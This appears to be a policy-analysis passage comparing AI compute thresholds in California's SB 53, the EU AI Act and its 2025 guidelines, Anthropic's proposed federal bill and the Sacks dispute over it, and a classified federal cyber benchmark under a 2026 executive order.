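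The Department of Technology therefore faces a choice when it sends the legislature its first recommendations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* says that the threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems, which favours raising 10^26. But in SB 53's findings, published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature warns that smaller companies and models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. That concern favours lowering the threshold or adding a different test.

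## The European line at 10^25 operations

In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. The European Union also wrote a threshold into its AI Act, but told the European Commission, its executive, to keep it up to date. The Commission can also include models below the threshold, and it publishes guidance on how developers should count operations. The threshold is still the 10^25 operations that negotiators agreed on in December 2023, but the Commission has since made other choices that affect which companies have duties under the act.

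### How the act sorts models

The act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. Developers must document these models, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", the act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, its developer must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack.

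According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, a model falls into this stricter category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the first condition, so the duties can begin before anybody has tested it.

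The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before the model meets the condition, as soon as it is clear that it will. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons point out that developers are expected under the act to know in advance, because they have to reserve computing power long before a large training run. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the category if the Commission finds the arguments too weak.

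How often developers will need this exception depends on what "high impact" means. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, part of the act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because that standard rises every year while the threshold stays at 10^25, a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would be above the threshold today but probably well behind the best models. Its developer might have a reasonable case for an exception, since Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a challenge must be based on the model's capabilities. If many developers were in this position, the Commission would have to grant many exceptions, raise the threshold, or accept a category much wider than its definition.

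A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The Commission could still designate the second model as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the act. According to the recital, these include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

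The Commission can amend Annex XIII and the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by statute. The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. They can also revoke the Commission's power, which otherwise renews automatically every five years.

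### How negotiators reached 10^25

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, classified AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council added general-purpose AI to its position in December 2022 but left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later. Parliament went further in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made these models famous. It wanted duties for developers of foundation models of any size, so it didn't need a compute threshold.

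A threshold became useful in autumn 2023, when negotiators looking for a compromise discussed tiers that would reserve the heaviest duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI, had been arguing that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Mistral had good access to government, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022.

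The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes legislators as divided on everything from scope to enforcement before they compromised in December. Parliament kept binding duties for general-purpose models, though the duties were light for most developers. The three governments got a high threshold for the heavier duties and a code of practice that companies could use to show compliance. Algolia's *Article 52a*, an earlier draft with different numbering, already includes the 10^25 threshold and gives the Commission the power to amend it.

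The recital explains why the act uses compute, which it calls "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, but not why the threshold is 10^25. Negotiators most likely wanted a round number that would cover the best model on the market. The Commission said at the time that the threshold captured OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates in *Data-Centric AI Governance* put GPT-4's training compute at about twice the threshold and that of Anthropic's Claude 2 at about 40% of it.

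Mistral and Aleph Alpha were below the threshold. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, which came out the same week as the deal, has about 13 billion active parameters and would have needed some 130 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Aleph Alpha's largest Luminous model, with 70 billion parameters, would have needed about 24 trillion. Meta was training its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens at the time.

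France and Germany may have secured a threshold that excluded their national champions, or negotiators may have set it at the frontier for ordinary reasons, since neither company had reached the frontier. Mixtral was so far below the threshold that 10^24 would probably have excluded it as well. Anthropic was also excluded, although no government represented it in the negotiations. The lobbying probably had more influence on whether most developers would get light duties than on the exact number. Any advantage was also likely to be temporary, because a company that wants to catch up with OpenAI will eventually train models of that size.

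### The July 2025 guidelines

The act left several questions about its scope open, including how large a model has to be to count as general-purpose and who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. The European Commission answered them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that disagrees has to be ready for a dispute with its regulator.

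The guidelines use an indicator of 10^23 operations for the wider category of general-purpose models. A model above it counts as general-purpose if it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 operations, because it does one narrow task. An unusually versatile model qualifies even if it falls below 10^23.

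Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two texts and shows that the figure was 10^22 in the consultation draft. The Commission explains the tenfold increase in a footnote. The act says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose, so the Commission looked at how much compute such models used. Several of its examples were below 10^23. It dropped those examples because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research, which made them "unrepresentative" of models that the act should cover.

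There is a decent argument for that, since the act exempts models used for research before they reach the market. But a one-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the new figure, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If a startup sells a model of that size trained on 5 trillion tokens, the training takes 3 × 10^22 operations, so the draft indicator would have covered the model and the final one does not. Small commercial developers therefore gained from a decision about which examples to leave out, and no legislator voted on it.

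Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes responsible for the result as its provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the indicator of such a change as a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Companies often can't know the original's training compute, and Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds for this case. If the original has systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 operations.

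The more compute a model took to train, the more a company can spend modifying it before reaching the one-third indicator for becoming a provider. A third of the compute that trained Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore spend 1.2 × 10^25 modifying that model and stay below the indicator, even though training a model from scratch with that much compute would cross the systemic-risk threshold. SB 1047 would have used a fixed 3 × 10^25 for the same purpose, which avoids this problem but would have let anyone rebuild a small model completely. The Commission can still consider whether a change was significant regardless of the indicator, though a company planning its budget will presumably look at the indicator first.

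Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines to mean that a smaller or more efficient variant of a larger general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose. This narrows the loophole created by distillation, at least for the basic duties.

### How a counting rule can move a model

The act's count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, but someone still has to decide what belongs to each step, and that decision can matter as much as the threshold.

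By the usual formula, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations. If 2 trillion of those tokens are synthetic and were generated by a model with 300 billion parameters, generating them adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. The total is then 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

But developers often generate several drafts and keep only the best. If the larger model wrote four drafts for every one the developer kept, generating the data took 4.8 × 10^24 operations, and the total is 1.32 × 10^25. The same model is then above the threshold if discarded drafts count and below it if they don't.

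Recital 111 does not mention discarded drafts. An annex to the guidelines deals with questions of this kind. It covers what developers should estimate and offers two methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. The Commission has said it will review and update the guidelines as technology and the market change.

### The scientific panel

The act provides for a scientific panel that can help officials find dangerous models by sending the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then investigate or designate the model, but it is not required to.

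*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. No member may be an employee or contractor of an AI provider during their term if the tie could affect their independence. Members must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close family, and the secretariat publishes the declarations. These rules protect fairly strongly against company influence, but they do not stop someone from joining the panel straight from a developer or leaving to join one.

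The panel is much less independent of the Commission, which chooses the members, appoints the chair, pays for work that the AI Office requests and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the secretariat. Members can start work on an alert without asking anyone, but sending it takes a majority of the panel, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. A request for information from a developer needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can refuse it.

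The panel is well placed to tell the Commission that it has missed a model, but has little power to make a reluctant Commission act. Publishing alerts would help, because the Commission would then have to explain itself. The regulation provides for publishing the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to trade secrets and the Union's strategic interests, but it does not list alerts among the documents to publish.

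Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the Commission has convened the panel of 60 experts and appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser. In October 2026 the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, cited the panel's recommendations in defending the act's ability to keep up with AI, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

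### Measuring and updating the threshold

The Joint Research Centre also runs a pool of experts who advise the AI Office on categorising models, and the Commission drew on their advice for the guidelines. Among outside researchers, Ansari credits Erben and colleagues with the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold, a framework for defining, measuring and updating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The act has no schedule or formula for updates, but requires the Commission to act "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art.

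That instruction is unclear because the act's two examples of developments that could justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, can support opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of ability, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leaders. The European Commission seems to lean towards the second aim. It wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that updates should ensure the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", and that it might add further thresholds as well as adjusting the existing one.

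On that reading, an increase is overdue. The threshold covered one or two known models in December 2023. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median projections in which even a threshold of 10^26 would cover more than 30 models by the end of 2028. An official count should eventually come from the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish and update under Article 52.

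As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a new number, designated a model below the threshold or announced a decision on a contested notification. It may have settled a challenge privately, since Article 52 does not require it to publish its reasons. It also had little power to enforce the rules until August 2, 2026, when it became able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month it sent requests for information about safety and security, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, which it has not named.

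The Commission can also narrow the category in practice by choosing whom to investigate. SaferAI was one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should concentrate on the few companies building the most capable models. That makes sense for an office with limited staff, but it would leave many developers above 10^25 with duties that nobody was checking.

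### Elected bodies, officials and developers

Under the act, elected bodies set the initial threshold, Commission officials can revise it, and developers report the operation count that determines whether it applies to them. The officials' role in these definitions goes beyond revising the threshold.

| What can change | Who decides | What can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The 10^25 threshold | Commission, by delegated act | Objection by Parliament or Council |
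| The criteria in Annex XIII | Commission, by delegated act | Objection by Parliament or Council |
| The designation of one model | Commission | Reassessment by the Commission, after six months |
| The guidance on counting and modification | Commission, by guidelines | A contrary ruling by the Court of Justice |

Critics could object on democratic grounds that the threshold is too important for officials to revise. It determines which companies bear the act's heaviest duties, a question over which governments nearly abandoned the negotiations. The EU's treaties allow delegation only for the "non-essential" parts of a law, and a number with this effect is arguably essential. The veto is also a limited safeguard, because Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council only with a qualified majority of governments. A change could therefore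 take effect even if most members of Parliament who voted opposed it.

Defenders of delegation usually reply that legislation is too slow. The AI Act took more than three years from first draft to final text, and at fourfold growth a year the largest training runs would have grown about eightyfold in that time. Scrutiny of a delegated act lasts at most six months, in which the largest runs would double. They can add that legislators made the essential choice, to regulate the most advanced models, and left officials to work out which models those are.

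Recent events weaken this reply a little. The Commission proposed a package of amendments to the act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it was in force by late July 2026. Legislators can evidently change the act in about eight months when they face a deadline, but they did not change the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has had its faster procedure since August 2024 and has not used it on the threshold either. So far the delay has come less from the procedure than from the lack of agreement on where to set the threshold.

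Delegation with a veto still seems better than California's arrangement for a number that everyone expects to go out of date. The guidelines are harder to defend on democratic grounds. A delegated act raising the threshold from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 would take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objected. A change to the guidelines on what compute developers count could put some of the same models below the threshold without giving either body a formal chance to object. The Commission did consult the public for a month on the 2025 guidelines and showed member states a version before publishing. But companies have the staff to answer a technical consultation in a month, and most members of the public would not know that it mattered.

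Developers' role in the process gets the least attention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. A developer whose compute is near 10^25 operations can choose between estimation methods, and only it knows how many draft estimates it discarded. The Commission can now demand records and fine a company that misleads it, but it would have to suspect that a model was over the threshold before it could use those powers against a developer that never notified it.

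## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the dispute over a 10^25 line

European legislators chose the 10^25 threshold, and developers report the counts that determine whether it applies to them. In the United States, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a threshold in a plan for regulation published in June 2026. The plan uses the European figure, which is a tenth of California's. Anthropic then gave a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation.

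David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, says this line would burden startups and protect companies like Anthropic. Many AI safety advocates instead complain that the draft bill would leave the government too little power over the companies it covers.

### The June framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply only to developers that build models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic says the scope reflects its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but gives no data to support the 10^25 figure.

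The size test resembles the one for SB 53's heavier duties, with two differences. California counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, while Anthropic would count only revenue from AI, which could leave out a bank or retailer that trains a large model for its own use. Anthropic's bill also has a spending test, which would cover rich laboratories with no sales that a revenue test alone would miss. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) describes an earlier version with a revenue cutoff of about $100 million. Anthropic raised the cutoff fivefold within a year, as California's legislators did with theirs, so companies with revenue between the two figures would no longer meet it.

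Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and hire an outside evaluator. A government agency would review the coverage criteria at least once a year, though the framework is unclear on whether the agency could change them. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a capability threshold might work better than one based on compute.

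### The October draft and the November proposals

Politico published the confidential draft bill on October 16. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

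Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the harm figures came directly from California law, in a reply quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The figures do match those in that law, SB 53, but there they mostly determine which risks a company has to plan for and report, while in the draft they determine when the government can stop a model. If a figure is too high in a reporting law, officials miss some information. If it is too high in this bill, they would have to leave a model on the market that they expected to kill 40 people. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that some harms, such as fraud, would never count.

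The word "imminent" may matter as much as the numbers. The June framework defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", which is easier to show for an unreleased model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it.

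The draft does improve on SB 53 in at least two ways. Cimino said that it requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and that it lets a court stop a company from using a model internally as well as from releasing it.

However, the draft makes far less provision for revising the rules than Anthropic's framework does. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the draft's rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent". Commerce could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so only Congress could make those rules stricter. Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that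 Anthropic's framework opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. Cimino promised to revise that part of the draft and said it was probably time to revisit the harm figures too.

Amodei's proposals of November 30 went further. As Common Dreams (2026) summarises them, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before proceeding. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists the principles and gives "unacceptable risk" as the test for blocking a model. That phrase is much broader than the October wording, and somebody would have to decide what it means.

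| Proposal | Who or what it covers | When government could block a model | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Developers above 10^25 that also meet the size test | Several options, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency, possibly through a court |
| October draft | Models above 10^25, by Sacks's account | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three sources | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
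| November outline | New frontier models | Unacceptable risk | Government, through an administrative process |

### Sacks's case against the line

Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture since October 2025, well before the bill existed. The day after the leak, he asked in a post whether 10^25 was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. He said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

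He returned to the point on the day of Amodei's essay. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line. Rules meant for the strongest systems would therefore also cover developers of much weaker ones, and the richest companies could most easily absorb the cost.

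The economic part of this argument is sound, though limited. Tests, reports and outside evaluations cost roughly the same whatever a company earns. If they cost $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on them, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contrasts audits with product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so falls more heavily on large firms. Large companies have admitted the advantage. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that Facebook had the resources to comply with new rules but a smaller company might struggle.

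In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly that could slow down whenever it liked, and told them to stop pretending they needed evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". He has also objected to federal testing more broadly, comparing it to a motor vehicle office where every model waits in a queue while China catches up. That objection would also apply to a threshold of 10^27, though fewer companies would have to wait.

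Sacks says Anthropic would gain from a lower line. He may himself gain from a higher one, because he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups.

If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, his factor of a hundred is about three years and four months of growth. A line a hundred times below the frontier is therefore roughly where the frontier was in the summer of 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model.

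### What a 10^25 run costs

Whether the line would reach most startups depends partly on what it costs to cross it. An Nvidia H100, a chip that companies commonly rent for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, some 40% of its rated speed. So

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million. A company that rented 4,000 chips would finish in around ten weeks. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. Heim and Koessler assume a lower rental price, which would roughly halve these costs. None of these figures includes salaries, data or failed experiments, so a company would need considerably more than $14 million to build a good model with 10^25 operations.

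Without a size test, then, a startup that has raised $100 million could already afford to cross the line. Doing so is far beyond the means of most startups, which build products on other companies' models and train little themselves. But more startups would be able to afford it as computation gets cheaper. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If rental prices follow that trend, a 10^25 run will cost about $3.5 million in five years and less than $1 million in ten. Better algorithms wouldn't make the operations cheaper, but they would make a model of that size more useful, which would give more startups a reason to train one.

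A careless counting rule could bring startups under the law much sooner. SB 53's definition, which Counsel Stack publishes, adds the compute for the original training run to the compute for any later fine-tuning or other material modification. Anthropic's framework doesn't specify how to count. If a federal law counted the original run toward the total of anyone who fine-tuned the model, a startup could cross the 10^25 line by spending a few thousand dollars to adapt Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley would then look quite reasonable.

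The size test removes most of the problem. A startup could do a 10^25 run every week and still spend less than $1 billion a year on those runs. It could also qualify through revenue, but a company that earns $50 million from AI and doubles its sales every year would need more than three years to reach $500 million, and few people would call it a small startup by then.

Sacks would still have a point about some medium-sized companies. A firm with a popular AI product and one modest model of its own could have the same duties as OpenAI. Much would depend on how officials interpreted "AI-derived" revenue, which the framework doesn't define. A software company might, for example, have to count every subscription that came with an AI assistant.

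It therefore matters whether the bill keeps the size test. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the size test to the June framework, not the draft. Bores said the draft closely matched the framework, which suggests the test survived, but Sacks's prediction makes more sense if it didn't. Either way, the dispute over startups is mostly about this test. Moving the compute line from 10^25 to 10^26 would make crossing it ten times as expensive, which would delay the problem by about eight years at the historical rate of price decline.

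### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in early December that the lower line would cover more of his own company's models. Sina's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) reports the claim behind his reply, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of ability. McCandlish also noted that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it endorsed SB 53 the year before.

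If the claim is right, it is probably the most useful new evidence in this dispute. It would weaken Sacks's use of 10^27 as the measure of the frontier, because some of the most capable models were trained with less than a tenth of that compute. The largest runs may well be near 10^27, as fourfold growth would predict, but other models seem to have reached similar capability with much less. The claim would also reveal a weakness in the state laws. SB 53 requires a public report only on models above 10^26, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without one.

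Nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this yet, because McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and no counting method. A model just below 10^26 when only pre-training is counted could be above it under California's method, which also counts reinforcement learning. Some of the smaller Claude models may be below 10^25 as well, in which case the change would make no difference to them.

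McCandlish also said he could not see rivals' numbers. Without them, he can't know how many more of their models the lower line would cover, so he can't work out who would gain from it.

### Who gains from the proposals

McCandlish's reply addresses the accusation that Anthropic chose a line to exempt itself, but not Sacks's view that Anthropic would be covered and would mind less than its rivals. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and reports on its models, so extending the rules to more of its models may cost it much less than it would cost a competitor with no safety staff. But the size test would limit the rules to companies with hundreds of millions in revenue or a research budget above $1 billion, which could afford to hire safety staff.

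A 10^25 line could hurt Anthropic in its competition with OpenAI. If OpenAI's main models are above 10^26 and most of Anthropic's are not, the state laws currently require more reports from OpenAI, and the lower line would end that advantage for Anthropic. If Anthropic had wanted only lighter rules, it could have supported the Great American AI Act, a draft in Congress. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft largely kept the states' figure of 10^26 and added a revenue test.

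Anthropic would benefit more clearly from the provisions unrelated to compute. The bill would override state law, set a high bar for blocking a model and require the judge to consider harm to the developer. All three would help a company whose models the government might want to block.

Anthropic had recent reason to worry about that. According to Reason, the Trump administration banned the export of two of the company's newest models in June, and the Pentagon had earlier labelled it a supply chain risk. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than weak rules for everyone. Bullock, more charitably, thought that somebody who took safety seriously might still limit these powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked. That is probably the best defence of the draft, but it supports safeguards against abuse, which don't require a threshold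 of 50 casualties.

### Whether 10^25 is the better line

The best argument for 10^25 is that a line at 10^26 apparently misses models that advance the frontier. Sharing Europe's figure would also simplify compliance, if the US and Europe counted compute the same way. But a 10^25 line would cover many models no longer near the frontier, as it already does in Europe. The size test would reduce the number of companies covered, but those companies would still have duties for their older and weaker models above the line.

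The size test could also exempt laboratories that can afford to train frontier models. A laboratory that earns $400 million a year from AI and spends $900 million on research would fall outside the framework completely, although it could pay for six runs of 10^26 operations a year. Anthropic itself says a developer can advance the frontier with less than one such run. There may be very few laboratories like this, but a law about catastrophic risk should cover them. SB 53 handles them better because its basic duties apply to any developer above 10^26 operations, whatever it earns. A federal law could likewise impose light duties on every developer above some compute line and reserve the expensive ones for large companies.

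Developers have begun to propose other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but, as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning. Chip rental records also give outsiders a rough idea of compute but not of loss, so loss would be harder to verify, and a regulator that switched to it would depend even more on what developers chose to report.

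### Authorship and trust

Even if 10^25 is the right number, it may matter that Anthropic proposed it. Legislators can't check the company's compute figures, so they have to decide how much to trust them, knowing that the company has a stake in where the threshold is set. Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry influences it. The channels they named most often were:

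- agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 of the 17)
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- academic capture, for example through research funding (10)
- information management, or control over what policymakers learn (9)
- cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire (7)
- media capture (7)

The counts show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often it changed a law, and the interviews well predate this dispute. They still help identify what to look for. The June framework could set the agenda by being the most detailed text available, and circulating a draft bill is ordinary advocacy. The compute disclosure raises the problem of information management, because Anthropic chose which fact to release and nobody outside the company can see the rest.

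The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Their concern is closer to Calvin's complaint about the draft than to Sacks's. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, have a similar worry about Amodei's November proposals. They argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so companies could continue to act dangerously with the government's approval.

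Companies often give legislators draft text, and they often know things legislators don't. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill. Keeping the draft secret probably did more damage than writing it. Anthropic had published the 10^25 line in June, when anyone could criticise it, but the public learned from a leak about the stricter test for blocking a model.

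Some of this is fairly easy to fix. Anthropic could give a regulator each model's compute count and its counting method, and let the regulator publish how many models from each company fall between 10^25 and 10^26. To test the company's intentions, Bullock wants other people to write the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes. Anthropic would then have to say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that it won't, but says he would love to be wrong.

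## A classified federal test that decides which models are covered

The Trump administration's reviews of new AI models depend on a classified threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the European Union's of 10^25 are public. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on June 2, 2026, bases the federal threshold on a model's hacking ability instead of its training compute. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's code-breaking and cyber intelligence service, decides which models are covered.

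### The text of the order

The order was largely a response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which in April had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An early draft would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and the review period shrank from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed.

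Section 3 of the text published by the White House (2026) gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark, a standard set of tests, measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and determines when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government early access to it. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, to receive the model before the public does.

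The NSA director decides which models to designate, but he has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other defence officials, none of whom has a veto. Press accounts often leave out this consultation and say he designates models alone. It is also not entirely clear what he decides, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, which would mean that one official sets the standard and judges which models meet it.

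The criteria are secret. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", and the order sets no deadline for telling a developer the result.

The order provides no appeal, and under Section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The unpublished framework may still include a review, and a developer might be able to sue under another law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes developers' ability to challenge a designation as "limited", partly because the record is classified. Formally, a developer can also decline to take part.

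The 30 days are a maximum, and they run before the developer gives the model to trusted partners. Many reports wrongly say they run before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, the public would wait 60 days. David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because developers could fit the review around their other work before a launch. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he also said the framework was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but that limit isn't in the order.

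The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work under Section 3. They consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the federal AI Safety Institute. The order doesn't name the center, and NIST isn't among the bodies the NSA director must consult about his determination.

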